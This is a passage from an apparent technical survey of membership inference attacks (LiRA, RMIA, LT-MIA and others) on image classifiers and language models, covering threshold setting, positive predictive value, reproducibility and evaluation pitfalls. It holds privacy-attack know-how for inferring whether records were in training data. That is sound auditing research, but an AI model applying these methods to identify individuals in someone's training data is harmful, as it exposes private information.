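With different sources, each attack on its own did no better than guessing. Zarifzadeh and colleagues got much better results, even with the same attack by Ye and colleagues, which kept an AUC above 0.61 in their test. The result is also worse than the shift alone would suggest. On the mixed data, the target correctly classified about 80% of its training images and 60% of new ones. If the ImageNet target had a similar gap, flagging every correctly classified picture as a training image would be right about 60% of the time, without any shadow models. Unsuitable shadow models can add errors to that signal, but it would be odd for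 them to remove it entirely in four different attacks.

The success of the combined attack is just as hard to explain. Combining near-random verdicts normally gives another near-random verdict, yet this attack had an AUC of 0.80 and found slightly more members with shadow data from the wrong population than with data from the right one. Wang and colleagues used the true membership labels to set each attack's threshold, which an outsider couldn't do, but that advantage seems too small to explain the result. Until someone reproduces it, an auditor shouldn't count on combining attacks to overcome a difference in population.

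### When the tested records are unusual

The shadow models may be trained on data from the right population while the tested records come from a different one. The result then depends on whether the unusual records are members.

Unusual members are often easy to find, as Carlini and colleagues showed by adding pictures from other sources to the training data. But the attack has to judge each record separately to find them. Wang and colleagues mislabeled 300 of the 15,000 pictures used to train a CIFAR-10 model. Over six runs, LiRA and the attack by Watson and colleagues each found nearly all of them. Shokri and colleagues' attack classifier did worse on these pictures than on ordinary members.

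Wang and colleagues explain that the classifier had no such extreme examples to learn from, whereas the other two attacks compare the target model with shadow models on the same picture.

Unusual non-members are a different problem. An attacker trying to reconstruct training data may generate a huge number of candidates and use a membership attack to pick out the training examples. Most candidates will be unlike anything in the training set, and the attack has to reject nearly all of them.

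The 2025 version of the paper by Liu and colleagues includes such a test. The targets were trained on CIFAR-10, and the non-members came either from the same population or from CINIC-10. The table gives the share of members found.

| Attack | Shadow models | Ordinary non-members, 0.1% FPR | CINIC-10 non-members, 0.1% FPR | Ordinary non-members, 1% FPR | CINIC-10 non-members, 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
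| Single threshold | 0 | 0.05% | 0.29% | 1.17% | 2.65% |
| Ye and colleagues | 8 | 0.48% | 0.05% | 5.49% | 2.06% |
| LiRA, offline | 8 | 1.73% | 0.81% | 8.32% | 6.26% |
| RMIA, offline | 8 | 1.35% | 1.34% | 5.55% | 5.57% |
| BMIA | 1 | 2.28% | 1.62% | 8.87% | 7.96% |

The unfamiliar non-members made LiRA and the attack by Ye and colleagues clearly worse, while RMIA's results hardly changed. The simplest attack, which applies one threshold to the target's confidence, improved almost sixfold at an FPR of 0.1%, though it still found few members. It improved because the target was less confident about the unfamiliar pictures, so fewer of them got above the threshold, which had nothing to do with membership.

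Zarifzadeh and colleagues varied the share of unfamiliar pictures among the non-members. As that share rose, the AUC increased for the single-threshold attack and RMIA but decreased for LiRA and the attack by Ye and colleagues. All four attacks tended to find fewer of the members when no false positives were allowed, so even RMIA evidently gave a few unfamiliar pictures very high scores.

RMIA's rising AUC may partly come from how Zarifzadeh and colleagues set up the attack. They divided the target's probability by the midpoint between the shadow models' average and 1, instead of by the average itself. Suppose the target and the shadow models all give an unfamiliar picture a probability of 0.3. The ratio is 0.3 / 0.65, or 0.46. If they all give an ordinary non-member 0.9, its ratio is 0.9 / 0.95, or 0.95. The target's probability matches the shadow models' for both pictures, so neither ratio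 is evidence of membership, but the unfamiliar picture gets a much lower score. That helps an attacker who is sorting through unrealistic candidates. The higher AUC doesn't mean that the target leaks more about its real training data, and Zarifzadeh and colleagues warn that these results aren't comparable with those of the ordinary membership game.

They also tested the attacks on images of pure noise. LiRA did significantly worse than guessing, giving many noise images higher scores than real members. This test used a single target model, which may exaggerate the effect. A classifier responds to all noise images in much the same way, so a model that happens to be unusually confident about some of them may be confident about thousands.

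### When an attack detects the source instead of membership

The single-threshold attack in Liu and colleagues' test improved because the members and non-members came from different sources. Such a difference can also make a model appear to leak membership information when it doesn't.

In the hospital example, the members are all from 2020 and the non-members are all from 2024. Suppose the hospital changed its diagnosis codes in between, and 60% of the 2020 records contain a code that no longer exists. Without using the model, anyone can flag the records with the old code and find 60% of the members with no false positives.

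An attack that sees only the model's outputs can benefit from the same difference. A model trained on records from 2020 will probably be more confident about other records from that year too, as in this invented example:

| Records | In the training set? | Average probability of the correct treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Yes | 0.95 |
| 2020 | No | 0.93 |
| 2024 | No | 0.75 |

The first and last rows differ by 0.20, but only 0.02 of that gap comes from membership, and the rest comes from the year. This attack would probably classify a particular 2020 patient as a member whether or not the patient was in the training set.

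Shadow models that are trained on 2020 records, like the target, remove much of this error. They are also more confident about records from that year, so an attack that compares the target with them mostly corrects for this higher confidence. Shadow models trained on 2024 records make the error worse. They have low confidence on every 2020 record, so the target's confidence looks suspiciously high for members and non-members alike.

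To check for this problem, a tester can try to tell the two groups apart without querying the target:

1. Divide the tested members into two halves, and do the same with the non-members.
2. Train an ordinary classifier on one half of each group to predict which group a record belongs to. Give it only the records themselves, including any dates or formatting that the attack could have used.
3. Run this classifier on the other halves, and measure its TPR at the same FPR as the attack's.
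4. Compare the two results.

Suppose the attack finds 45% of members at an FPR of 1%, and the classifier that never queries the target finds 40%. The attack's result is then almost no evidence of a leak, since the records alone were enough to find nearly as many members. This doesn't prove that the attack relied on the same difference between the groups. The tester can check this by running the attack on a model trained on neither group, as described earlier.

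A classifier that does no better than guessing is reassuring only if it was capable of finding a difference. For example, a simple classifier that looks only at individual words might miss a change in writing style. The classifier also needs enough training records, because with only a few dozen it could miss even an obvious difference.

The best solution is to avoid the difference. A developer can set aside a random part of the data before training and use it as the non-members. An outside attacker usually can't do this and has to look for non-members from the same source and period as the suspected members. Wang and colleagues warn that many tests of large language models instead took their non-members from web pages published after the developer finished collecting the training data.

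## Setting the threshold and checking whether an accusation holds

A membership attack gives each record a score, and someone has to decide how high a score justifies calling the record a member. In most published tests, researchers set this threshold using membership labels that an outsider doesn't have. They score the target model's members and non-members, then choose the threshold that wrongly flags, say, 0.1% of those non-members.

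Setting the threshold on the same non-members used to test the attack guarantees perfect precision at the lowest false-positive rates. In a test with 25,000 non-members, an FPR of 0.001% allows only 0.25 false positives, so the threshold has to be above every non-member's score. Every record the attack flags is then a member, however weak the attack is. When Jebreel and Sánchez set thresholds this way, every version of LiRA had 100% precision on every dataset, including one that found, on average, less than one of the target's training images.

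### Choosing a threshold without the target's labels

An outsider can take the threshold from the shadow models instead. Jebreel and Sánchez do it as follows:

1. Choose the FPR to aim for, such as 0.1%.
2. Pretend that one shadow model is the target, and score every record using the other shadow models.
3. Find the threshold that wrongly flags 0.1% of that model's non-members.
4. Repeat this for each shadow model, and take the median of the thresholds.
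5. Apply the median to the real target.

The median keeps one odd model from distorting the result. If five shadow models give thresholds of 3.9, 4.1, 4.2, 4.4 and 9.0 (invented numbers), the median is 4.2 and the mean is 5.1.

*Revisiting Membership Inference Under Realistic Assumptions* (Jayaraman, Wang and colleagues, 2020) proposed a simpler version, in which the attacker trains one model and picks the threshold that finds the most members at the chosen false positive rate. In its test of Yeom and colleagues' attack on shopping data, the membership advantage was 0.34 with the usual threshold, the average training loss, and 0.62 with a threshold tuned on the attacker's own model.

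How well a borrowed threshold works depends on the target. In Jebreel and Sánchez's tests on CIFAR-10, thresholds meant to give an FPR of 0.1% gave an average of 0.101% on overfitted targets and 0.189% on better-trained ones, where the rate also varied widely from target to target. When LiRA used one spread for all records instead of estimating each record's own, the average was 0.103% and the rate varied much less.

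Jebreel and Sánchez call shadow models the only realistic source of a threshold, but an outsider can at least check the threshold by querying the target with newly collected records, which are almost certainly non-members. If an attack that should flag 0.1% of non-members flags 2% of 5,000 such records, the threshold is too low for this target. The check is easiest with offline LiRA, because online LiRA would also need shadow models trained on the new records.

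### What a flag is worth

Even a correct threshold doesn't tell an attacker how likely a flagged record is to be a member. That probability is the positive predictive value (PPV), another name for precision. It depends on the membership prior π, the share of members among the tested records:

PPV = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

Suppose an attack has a TPR of 2% and an FPR of 0.1%, and someone runs it on 100,000 records:

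| Members among the 100,000 | Members flagged | Non-members flagged | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 (50%) | 1,000 | 50 | 95% |
| 10,000 (10%) | 200 | 90 | 69% |
| 1,000 (1%) | 20 | 99 | 17% |

The attack is equally good in all three rows. The last row has so many non-members that even a tiny error rate produces more false flags than true ones.

Most published tests use equal numbers of members and non-members, as in the first row. Jayaraman and colleagues argue that the prior is usually much lower when revealing membership could harm someone. Their example is a model trained on patients admitted to a hospital during an epidemic, with everyone else in the city as non-members. With 100 non-members for every member, an attack with a TPR of 99% and an FPR of 1% would have a membership advantage of 0.98, but only about half of the people it flagged would be members.

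The calculation is easier with odds. A flag multiplies the odds of membership by the ratio of TPR to FPR, which is 20 in the table. A prior of 1% means odds of 1 to 99, and the flag raises them to 20 to 99. To reach a PPV of 95%, the ratio has to be at least 19 at a prior of 50%, 171 at 10% and 1,881 at 1%. An attack with an FPR of 0.1% can't reach that PPV at the 1% prior even if it finds every member, because its ratio is at most 1,000.

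These are averages over all flagged records, and a record far above the threshold is more likely to be a member than one just over it. With LiRA, an attacker can use the record's own ratio instead. At a prior of 1%, the foggy ship's ratio of about 25 gives a 20% probability of membership, compared with 96% at a prior of 50%.

The prior depends on how the tester chose the records. Someone who runs an attack on the records of a whole city starts with a very low prior. A photographer who knows that a company downloaded most of the site where she posts her pictures starts with a high prior, so a modest attack result may be enough to convince her. When the prior is unknown, Jebreel and Sánchez recommend trying several plausible values.

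An attack can still work when the prior is low. Morgan, an attack by Jayaraman and colleagues, adds a little random noise to a record 100 times and counts how often the target's loss rises. Training tends to push the loss on a member close to a local minimum, so almost any change to the record raises it. Morgan flags a record if the count is high and the loss is low but not extremely low, because a loss near zero often means only that the record is easy to classify. With ten non-members for every member, its best PPV averaged 97.5% on shopping data and 93% on news articles. Even with equal numbers of members and non-members, the loss-threshold attack and Shokri and colleagues' attack never exceeded a PPV of about 73% on the shopping data at any threshold. The target models were overfitted, though, with a training accuracy of 100% and test accuracies of 71% and 84%.

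### LiRA against better-trained models

Jebreel and Sánchez used a realistic threshold and prior, and trained their target models more as a careful developer would. They used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, photographs of German traffic signs and the 100-class shopping data. For each dataset and training method, they trained 256 models and used each in turn as the target, with the other 255 as its shadow models.

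The baseline models used the training settings of Carlini and colleagues. The regularized models added the usual measures against overfitting, such as more varied augmentation, dropout and a stronger penalty on large parameters. A third group also used transfer learning, starting from a network trained on ImageNet. The table shows the share of members that online LiRA found at an FPR of 0.1%, with the target's test accuracy in parentheses. The thresholds still came from the target's own labels, so the differences come only from the training.

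| Data | Baseline | Regularized | Regularized, transfer learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10.3% (93.6%) | 2.7% (94.1%) | 0.5% (97.0%) |
| CIFAR-100 | 15.8% (69.3%) | 3.1% (68.2%) | 2.4% (83.6%) |
| Traffic signs | 0.3% (98.7%) | not tested | 0.1% (98.9%) |
| Shopping | 4.5% (94.9%) | 0.8% (93.2%) | not tested |

Better training cut the leak by a factor of about four to six with little or no loss of accuracy. On CIFAR-10, transfer learning cut it by another factor of five, but those models also had a different architecture, so pretraining may not explain the whole reduction. The test also covers only the pictures used to adapt the network, not the ImageNet pictures used to pretrain it.

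The attacker could have done somewhat better by using the same spread for all records. With that change, LiRA found 3.5% of members on the regularized CIFAR-10 models and 0.8% on those with transfer learning.

Jebreel and Sánchez suggest that developers watch the loss ratio, which is the test loss divided by the training loss. On CIFAR-10 the baseline had a ratio of 71, even though its accuracy gap was only about six percentage points, and regularization lowered the ratio to 1.9. Across 41 configurations, targets with a higher ratio generally leaked more. But the ratio is only a rough guide across datasets. The baseline CIFAR-100 models had a ratio of 10 and leaked more than the baseline CIFAR-10 models, whose ratio was 71. The baseline shopping models had a ratio of 1.7 and leaked more than the regularized CIFAR-10 models, whose ratio was 1.9.

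With thresholds taken from the shadow models, online LiRA had these average PPVs on CIFAR-10:

| Target | FPR aimed for | Members found | PPV, 50% prior | PPV, 10% prior | PPV, 1% prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.001% | 4.0% | 99.9% | 99.5% | 94.7% |
| Regularized | 0.001% | 0.2% | 98.4% | 90.9% | 66.5% |
| Transfer learning | 0.001% | 0.1% | 91.5% | 70.8% | 49.1% |
| Baseline | 0.1% | 10.2% | 99.0% | 91.9% | 51.2% |
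| Regularized | 0.1% | 2.8% | 95.4% | 72.8% | 21.6% |
| Transfer learning | 0.1% | 0.6% | 83.8% | 37.3% | 5.2% |

At an FPR of 0.1%, the source of the threshold hardly matters on average. Setting it with the target's own labels would give a PPV of about 22% for the regularized models at a 1% prior, almost the same as the 21.6% in the table. The low prior and the better training account for nearly all of the decline in PPV. An attacker can raise the PPV by aiming for a lower FPR, but on the regularized models the attack then correctly identifies only about 56 of the 25,000 members, instead of about 700.

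### What the average PPV hides

The PPV of 66.5% needs careful interpretation because Jebreel and Sánchez calculated a PPV for each target and then averaged them. For the same 256 targets, the mean TPR was 0.224% and the mean FPR was 0.033%. With a prior of 1%, those means give a PPV of only about 6%.

The gap comes from a few targets on which the attack wrongly flagged many non-members. The FPR had a standard deviation of 0.466 percentage points, 14 times its mean. A single target on which LiRA wrongly flagged about 7.5% of non-members would account for nearly all of both the mean and the standard deviation. That target would produce about 1,900 false accusations, but it would have the same weight as any other target in the average PPV.

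An attacker who picks a target at random can expect a PPV of 66.5%. If 256 attackers each took one of these targets, only about 6% of their combined accusations would be correct. An attacker has a good chance of noticing the worst cases, because the attack would flag thousands of records when it should flag almost none.

Even for ordinary targets, one false positive can change the PPV sharply. With 25,000 non-members, one false positive is an FPR of 0.004%. If the attack finds 0.2% of members, its PPV at a 1% prior is 100% with no false positives and about 34% with one. The average of 66.5% therefore mixes many perfect scores with many poor ones, and finding the true rate for any one target would require a much larger test.

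The version of LiRA with a shared spread mostly avoids these problems. On the same regularized models, it found 0.64% of members with a mean FPR of 0.002%, and its average PPV at a 1% prior was 80.1%. Calculating PPV from the mean rates gives about 76%, so no single bad target is distorting the average. The 66.5% is therefore a fair result for standard LiRA, but a sensible attacker could do better by using the shared spread.

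### Non-members that the test left out

A reported FPR covers only the kinds of non-members that the researchers tested. Hintersdorf, Struppek and Kersting attacked CIFAR-10 models with simple methods based on one shadow model (*To Trust or Not To Trust Prediction Scores for Membership Inference Attacks*, 2021). On a ResNet-18, flagging pictures by the model's highest predicted probability found 92% of members but also flagged 45% of non-members. The attacks wrongly flagged more than a third of the pictures in STL-10, a separate collection with similar content. They also flagged many pictures from an image generator, which can supply an unlimited number of false positives.

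This matters if someone wants to use an attack to prove that a company trained on stolen data. Hintersdorf and colleagues argue that such evidence would need to be highly accurate across different kinds of data and models. They also point out that the accused could hide the real members among non-members altered to get very confident outputs. The attacks they studied apply one rule to every picture, so the error rates don't carry over to LiRA, but LiRA also needs to be tested on realistic non-members.

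Hintersdorf and colleagues conclude that overconfidence protects training data, because an attacker learns little from a model that is confident about everything. Jebreel and Sánchez find that overconfident models leak the most, and Zhu and colleagues' theory supports this finding. The two sides are partly describing different effects, since members are harder to identify when the model is also confident about non-members, and easier to identify when it has extra confidence about members.

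The experiment behind the first claim is also ambiguous. Hintersdorf and colleagues reduced overconfidence in a dog-breed classifier with label smoothing, which trains a model to give slightly less certain answers, and the attack's AUC rose from 0.78 to about 0.86. But a Laplace approximation also reduced overconfidence and left the AUC at 0.78, so something specific to label smoothing may have caused the increase.

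### Whether another run would flag the same records

An attack used to identify particular people should identify the same ones each time it is run. Jebreel and Sánchez ran their CIFAR-10 experiment 12 times with identical settings, training 256 new models each time. They counted a picture as flagged in a run if LiRA detected it in at least one of the models trained on it. At an FPR of 0.001%, LiRA flagged 4,833 pictures across the 12 runs, but only 367 of them (7.6%) were flagged in every run.

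Requiring all 12 runs to agree is a strict test, and any two runs agreed on about half of the pictures that either flagged. Changing the architecture or other training settings between runs reduced the agreement further. Because each run also trained new targets, the result mainly shows that a record's exposure depends on chance events in training. Jebreel and Sánchez acknowledge that this doesn't rule out a real risk from a particular released model.

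For each picture, Jebreel and Sánchez took the median log-ratio across the models that had trained on it and subtracted the median across those that hadn't. The rankings of all 50,000 pictures by this difference were steadier, with a mean correlation of 83.5% between runs, where 100% would be an identical order.

The top of the ranking still changed a lot between runs. On average, two runs shared 330 of their 500 most exposed pictures, and all 12 runs shared 134. But about 90% of the pictures that dropped out of the top 1% stayed in the top 6%. A developer who wants to protect the most exposed people should therefore cover a wider group than the top of a single run's ranking.

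Different attacks also pick out different members. Wang and colleagues ran each of seven attacks six times at an FPR of 10% and collected all the members that each attack ever found. For most pairs of attacks, the members found by both made up less than 40% of those found by either. When they counted only the members that an attack found in all six runs, the overlap was mostly below 10%. (Jebreel and Sánchez cite the same study's results on repeated runs as being for an FPR of 0.1%, but its "0.1" means 10%.)

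Much of the disagreement between runs came from how the attacker divided the auxiliary data among the shadow models. Giving the shadow models the same starting parameters in every run made little difference. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, most attacks consistently found fewer than ten members.

At an FPR of 0.1%, Wang and colleagues' combination of four attacks, described earlier, found 5% of members on CIFAR-10, compared with 1% for the best single attack, and 28% on CIFAR-100, compared with 4%. An outsider, who lacks the labels used to set these thresholds, might do worse. Still, the results show that a developer shouldn't conclude that a record is safe because one attack missed it.

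### Giving every record the same risk of a false accusation

As explained earlier, a single threshold on LiRA's ratio puts some non-members at a much higher risk of being flagged than others. Jälkö and colleagues correct this by rescaling the target's output φ with the record's own OUT values:

z = (φ − μ_out) / σ_out

The sign of z is reversed for any record whose IN mean is lower than its OUT mean. If the OUT values for each record follow a normal distribution, a single threshold on z gives every non-member the same risk of being wrongly flagged as a member, as it does with the offline LiRA score.

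They tested this on census data and CIFAR-10 at an FPR of 1%. For a reliable reference, they trained 4,096 models and measured each record's TPR separately. Putting all the LiRA scores in one list overestimated the average TPR. The rescaled scores came close to the reference with only 64 models.

Jälkö and colleagues also correct for the reduced variance of models trained on parts of one fixed pool. The simplest correction divides the observed variance by 1 − N/N₊, where N/N₊ is the share of the pool in each training set. On the census data, this tended to overcorrect when that share was large, because it also scales up the variance from randomness in training. A more precise correction separates out this training variance by using models trained with two values of N/N₊.

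If a third of the observed variance for the foggy ship came from training, the more precise correction would give an AUC of 0.93, compared with 0.91 for the simple one. An auditor has to apply the correction to both the test outputs and the shadow models' curves. This requires the true labels, so the correction improves the measurement of a leak, but an attacker couldn't use it.

### How much to grant the attacker

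Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference Attacks*, set a demanding standard for a genuine threat. An attack needs a PPV of at least 95% at a 10% prior, so that a person whose record it flags can't plausibly deny being in the data. It has to work on a target model with an accuracy gap of at most ten percentage points and a test accuracy within 5% of the best available. It should also take less computing power than training that model. They find that the attacks they reviewed don't meet these conditions on realistic models.

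They also argue that a membership attack can't reveal anything new with certainty, whether the training set covers some or all of the population. Suppose an attacker wants to learn a patient's diagnosis. If the training set covers only some patients, the flagged record might belong to someone else who looks the same to the attacker. If it covers the whole population, everyone already knows that the patient is in it.

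This argument is strongest when the attacker knows only a few common facts about the person. It is weaker when the attacker has a detailed record that fits nobody else and the model's training data come only from patients with one disease, because membership then reveals the diagnosis. The limit on computing power is also strict, since ten shadow models of the size that Carlini and colleagues used take about an hour to train, which would hardly stop a motivated attacker.

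An attacker also doesn't need to be 95% sure to do harm. In the earlier example, a flag raised the probability of membership from 1% to 17%. That would be poor evidence in court, but an insurer might still treat the person differently. Jebreel and Sánchez accept that an attacker can use results with a moderate PPV to choose people to investigate further.

An auditor also has good reason to assume an attacker stronger than is realistic. A released model may stay in use for years while attacks improve, and the auditor can't know what data or computing power a future attacker will have. Zhu and colleagues, for example, assume unlimited shadow models as a worst case. An auditor can use the target's own labels to set the threshold for the same reason, and Jebreel and Sánchez describe the result as an upper bound. The failure of such a strong attacker is much better evidence of privacy than the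 failure of a realistic one. Averages also matter less to an auditor, because an attack that finds 4% of members overall may detect the most exposed person almost every time.

An attack strong enough to justify adding a defence may still be too weak to prove that a developer used a particular record. The accuser must set the threshold using data they actually have, and choose a prior that reflects what they knew beforehand.

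### Checking a reported result

- Find out who set the threshold. If the researchers used the target's own labels, the result is an upper limit on what an outsider could do with that attack.
- Count the false positives behind a low FPR, since there may be only a handful. Also check whether "0.1" means 0.1% or 10%.
- Recalculate the PPV with a realistic prior, by multiplying the prior odds by TPR divided by FPR.
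- Compare the target's training and test results, including the losses, with those of models that people actually use.
- Check that the tested non-members resemble the people or records that an attacker might wrongly accuse.
- Look for repeated runs, and for the worst target as well as the average.
- Ask whether the test was meant to find the worst case or to support a claim about one record.

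## Shadow models for large language models

A classifier gives one probability per class for a whole record. A language model works through a text one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word). At each position, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To turn these into one score for the text, attackers usually take the average loss:

L(x) = −(1/T) Σ log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1})

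T is the number of tokens and x_t is the token at position t. If a model gives the tokens in a three-token text probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.8, the losses are 0.69, 2.30 and 0.22, and the average loss is 1.07.

This average replaces the confidence in the correct class. LiRA otherwise works as before, comparing the target's loss on a text with the losses of IN and OUT models. Like an easy picture, a predictable text such as a standard legal notice has a low loss whether or not the model trained on it.

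### Why pretraining is the hard case

Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text from a vast collection. The Allen Institute for AI pretrained OLMo 2 1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, on 4 trillion tokens. An attacker would have to process 512 trillion tokens to pretrain 128 shadow models like it.

The membership signal is also weak because developers often make only about one pass over the data, so the model trains on most texts once, among many millions of others. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) adds that the boundary between members and non-members is unclear. A text outside the training set may share long passages with one inside it, and a paraphrase of a member may contain the same sensitive information without matching the original.

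Most researchers therefore attacked pretrained models without using shadow models, and the results were often close to guessing. It was unclear whether the attacks were too weak or the models leaked very little.

### An experiment with over 4,000 language models

Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) pretrained over 4,000 models for *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models*. The models used the same design as GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, and had between 10 million and 1 billion parameters. The training texts came from C4, a large collection of web pages.

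For each attack, they fixed a pool of texts and trained each shadow model on a random half of it. Their largest pool had about 100 million texts, whereas earlier studies had trained on fewer than 100,000. They used online LiRA with the loss as the score, after finding that its AUC was substantially higher than RMIA's.

To decide how many shadow models to use, the researchers attacked a model with 140 million parameters and about 7 million training texts. Going from 1 to 8 IN models per text raised the AUC by 13.3%, and going from 8 to 64 raised it by another 7.6%. Doubling from 128 to 256 added only 0.2%. They used 128 shadow models for most experiments, 64 IN and 64 OUT for each text. An attacker who wants very few false positives may need more.

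The main experiment used compute-optimal training, which is meant to produce the best model for a fixed amount of computation. A common rule is to train on 20 tokens per parameter. Each model made a single pass over its data.

| Parameters | Training tokens (20 per parameter) | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.2 billion | 0.592 |
| 85 million | 1.7 billion | 0.699 |
| 140 million | 2.8 billion | 0.678 |
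| 302 million | 6.0 billion | 0.689 |
| 489 million | 9.8 billion | 0.547 |
| 604 million | 12.1 billion | 0.654 |
| 1,018 million | 20.4 billion | 0.553 |

The attack beat guessing at every model size, but its AUC never reached 0.7. The AUC followed no clear trend with size, and differences in training settings may explain some of the variation. In another experiment, the 140-million-parameter model had an AUC of 0.573 after one pass, instead of 0.678. Hayes and colleagues attribute this to a very different learning rate and to variation between runs.

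Among models trained on the same 8.3 million texts, larger ones did leak more. For the 140-million-parameter model, the AUC peaked at 0.753 with about 1 million training texts and was below 0.7 with 10 million. Real models may therefore leak less about each text than the table suggests, since developers often train well past the compute-optimal point. OLMo 2 1B, for example, was trained on nearly 200 times as many tokens as the largest model in the table.

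### More passes over the data

Training on the same data more than once made the attack more successful. Hayes and colleagues trained a 44-million-parameter model for one pass over a full dataset and got an AUC of 0.620. They also trained the same kind of model for two passes over half of that dataset, which kept the total number of tokens the same. The AUC was 0.628 after the first pass and 0.744 after the second, so the increase came from the repetition rather than the smaller dataset. Over ten passes, the AUC for the 140-million-parameter model rose from 0.573 to 0.797.

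Despite these increases, the attack on the 44-million-parameter model found fewer members at the lowest false-positive rates after the second pass than after the first. An attacker therefore couldn't necessarily identify more people with confidence.

Hayes and colleagues conclude that strong membership attacks can succeed on pretrained language models, so the failure of weaker attacks doesn't prove that membership can't be inferred. They also conclude that this success is limited under typical training conditions, even for an attacker with 128 shadow models and data from the same source as the target's training data. An outsider attacking a commercial model would have neither the shadow models nor the data.

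### Which texts were exposed

Texts the model saw late in training were generally easier to identify, probably because less training followed to overwrite their effect. The texts easiest to identify also tended to be longer and contain more unusual words.

Even the highest scores were only moderately reliable. Of the 1,000 texts that scored highest in the attack on the 140-million-parameter model, 713 were members. If half of all the texts tested were members, a random 1,000 would include about 500 members, and a place in the top 1,000 would multiply the odds of membership by about 2.5. That would raise a prior membership probability of 1% to only 2.4%.

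Hayes and colleagues also checked whether the model could reproduce these 1,000 texts. They gave it the first 50 tokens of each and calculated the probability that it would generate the next 50. The highest probability was 0.67%, and most were below 10^−40. A successful membership attack on a text therefore doesn't imply that anyone could get the model to reproduce it.

Hayes and colleagues also tested whether the attack would find the same texts if the developer retrained the model. They trained 127 target models with 302 million parameters each on the same 500,000 texts, changing only the random seed, which determined the order of the data. They attacked all of the targets with one set of shadow models. The AUC stayed at about 0.75, but the results for individual texts varied between targets. For 18.4% of members, the attack at an FPR of 2% flagged the text in roughly half of the targets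 and missed it in the rest.

Hayes and colleagues call these verdicts coin flips and conclude that they aren't reliable evidence of membership, which seems too strong. The attack missed these members half the time, but this doesn't mean half its flags were wrong. Only 0.03% of non-members had such unstable verdicts, so a flag could still be good evidence. The experiment is a better reason to distrust the absence of a flag, since the attack might have flagged the same text if the developer had shuffled the data differently.

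### What one reference model can do

An attacker who can't train 128 shadow models may compare the target with just one model, usually called a reference model. The attacker subtracts the target's average loss on a text from the reference model's. A large difference suggests that the target trained on the text. With only one reference model, the attacker can't estimate how much each text's loss normally varies. If the attacker assumes the same spread for every text, offline LiRA ranks the texts exactly as this subtraction does.

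*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* measured how much the choice of reference model matters. The researchers reran the last 50 billion tokens of OLMo 2 1B's training before instruction tuning. They replaced a small part of the data with one document from each of 7,814 matched pairs, chosen by coin flip. The Allen Institute's original run used the same data in the same order, apart from the replacements, so it was an almost perfect OUT model.

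The table shows results for 4,832 pairs of documents that the model had not seen before and that the researchers inserted only once. The last column shows the number of pairs needed for an 80% chance of detecting that the model trained on a collection, with a 5% risk of a false alarm.

| Reference model | AUC | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|
| None, average loss only | 0.519 | |
| None, best of the other scores | 0.566 | |
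| Public checkpoint from before this stage | 0.603 | 87 |
| Same recipe and data, different order | 0.745 | 14 |
| The original run | 0.767 | 13 |

A reference model retrained on the exact data mixture did almost as well as the original run. An outsider would probably have to guess that mixture, and most attackers would have only the public checkpoint, which did much worse.

Even the original run identified only 3.8% of individual member documents at a false positive rate of 1%. Dividing each document's score by an estimate of its random error raised this to 8.8%. The evidence was much stronger for a collection, because random differences between documents average out.

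That works only if the non-members are closely matched, including by subject. Training the model on some physics and mathematics papers from arXiv, an online archive, also made it better at predicting others. The average log-probability per token rose by 0.042 for arXiv papers the researchers had not inserted. Inserting a paper added only 0.023 beyond this general improvement.

Repetition again made a large difference. At an FPR of 1%, the attack found 6% of arXiv papers inserted once, 14% of those inserted twice, 41% of those inserted four times and 79% of those inserted eight times. Each repeated group had only about 100 pairs, so one or two non-members determined the threshold.

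With a separate threshold for each source, the attack found 52% of short posts from StackExchange, a question-and-answer site, but only 5.5% of full arXiv papers, whereas Hayes and colleagues had found longer texts more exposed. The posts and papers also differ in style, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length.

When a document appeared in training also hardly mattered by the end. Early documents had a larger effect at first because the learning rate was higher, but the model had longer to forget them. The effect peaked at 0.084 for the earliest group and 0.022 for the latest. At the end, 21% and 82% of these peaks remained, which is about 0.018 for both groups. Whether late documents are more exposed may therefore depend on how the developer lowers the learning rate.

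### Attacks on pretrained models without a reference

The first two rows of the table fit the results of Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) in *CheckMIABench*. They attacked Pythia models, another open family, with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They used texts used in training before a saved checkpoint as members and texts used after it as non-members. The developers had shuffled the training data, so both groups came from the same distribution, without the differences in date or source that have made many attacks on language models look successful.

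None of the six attacks tested was significantly better than guessing, with AUCs between 0.487 and 0.513. Each AUC had a standard error of about 0.013, so the test could easily have missed an effect as small as the AUC of 0.519 in the OLMo experiment. An effect that small would be useless for identifying individual texts anyway.

### Fine-tuning makes shadow models affordable

Fine-tuning adapts a pretrained model to a smaller dataset, such as a company's emails. The developer often makes several passes over the data, so the model memorizes more of it. An attacker who knows which public model the developer started from can fine-tune shadow models from it, which takes far less computation than pretraining them.

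The attacks by Lu and colleagues, described earlier, show that shadow models can work well on language models trained on small datasets.

Ilić, Cvejoski and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Signature of Memorization in Autoregressive Language Models*, tested whether an attacker can train the attack model once and use it on any fine-tuned target. Their attack, LT-MIA, works as follows:

1. Fine-tune ten public language models on each of three text collections, leaving some texts out. This gives 30 models with known members and non-members.
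2. Run each text through the fine-tuned model and the public model it came from. For every token, record 154 numbers that describe the two models' predictions, such as their losses and how highly each ranked the correct token.
3. Train one small neural network on these numbers to tell members from non-members.
4. Collect the same numbers from the target and its public base model, and give them to the network.

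The 30 fine-tuned models do the same job as shadow models, since they supply outputs with known membership, although Ilić and colleagues say that their method removes the need for shadow models. Unlike shadow models, the fine-tuned models don't have to resemble the target. Salem and colleagues' data transferring attack uses the same idea, but LT-MIA learns from many models instead of one.

Taking 18,000 training texts from all 30 fine-tuned models, 600 from each, instead of from a single model raised the attack's AUC on new models and datasets from 0.796 to 0.860. The final version, trained on more texts, had an average AUC of 0.908 on seven new transformers, the standard type of language model. It also worked on three models with other designs, with AUCs of 0.936 to 0.972, although its training data came only from transformers.

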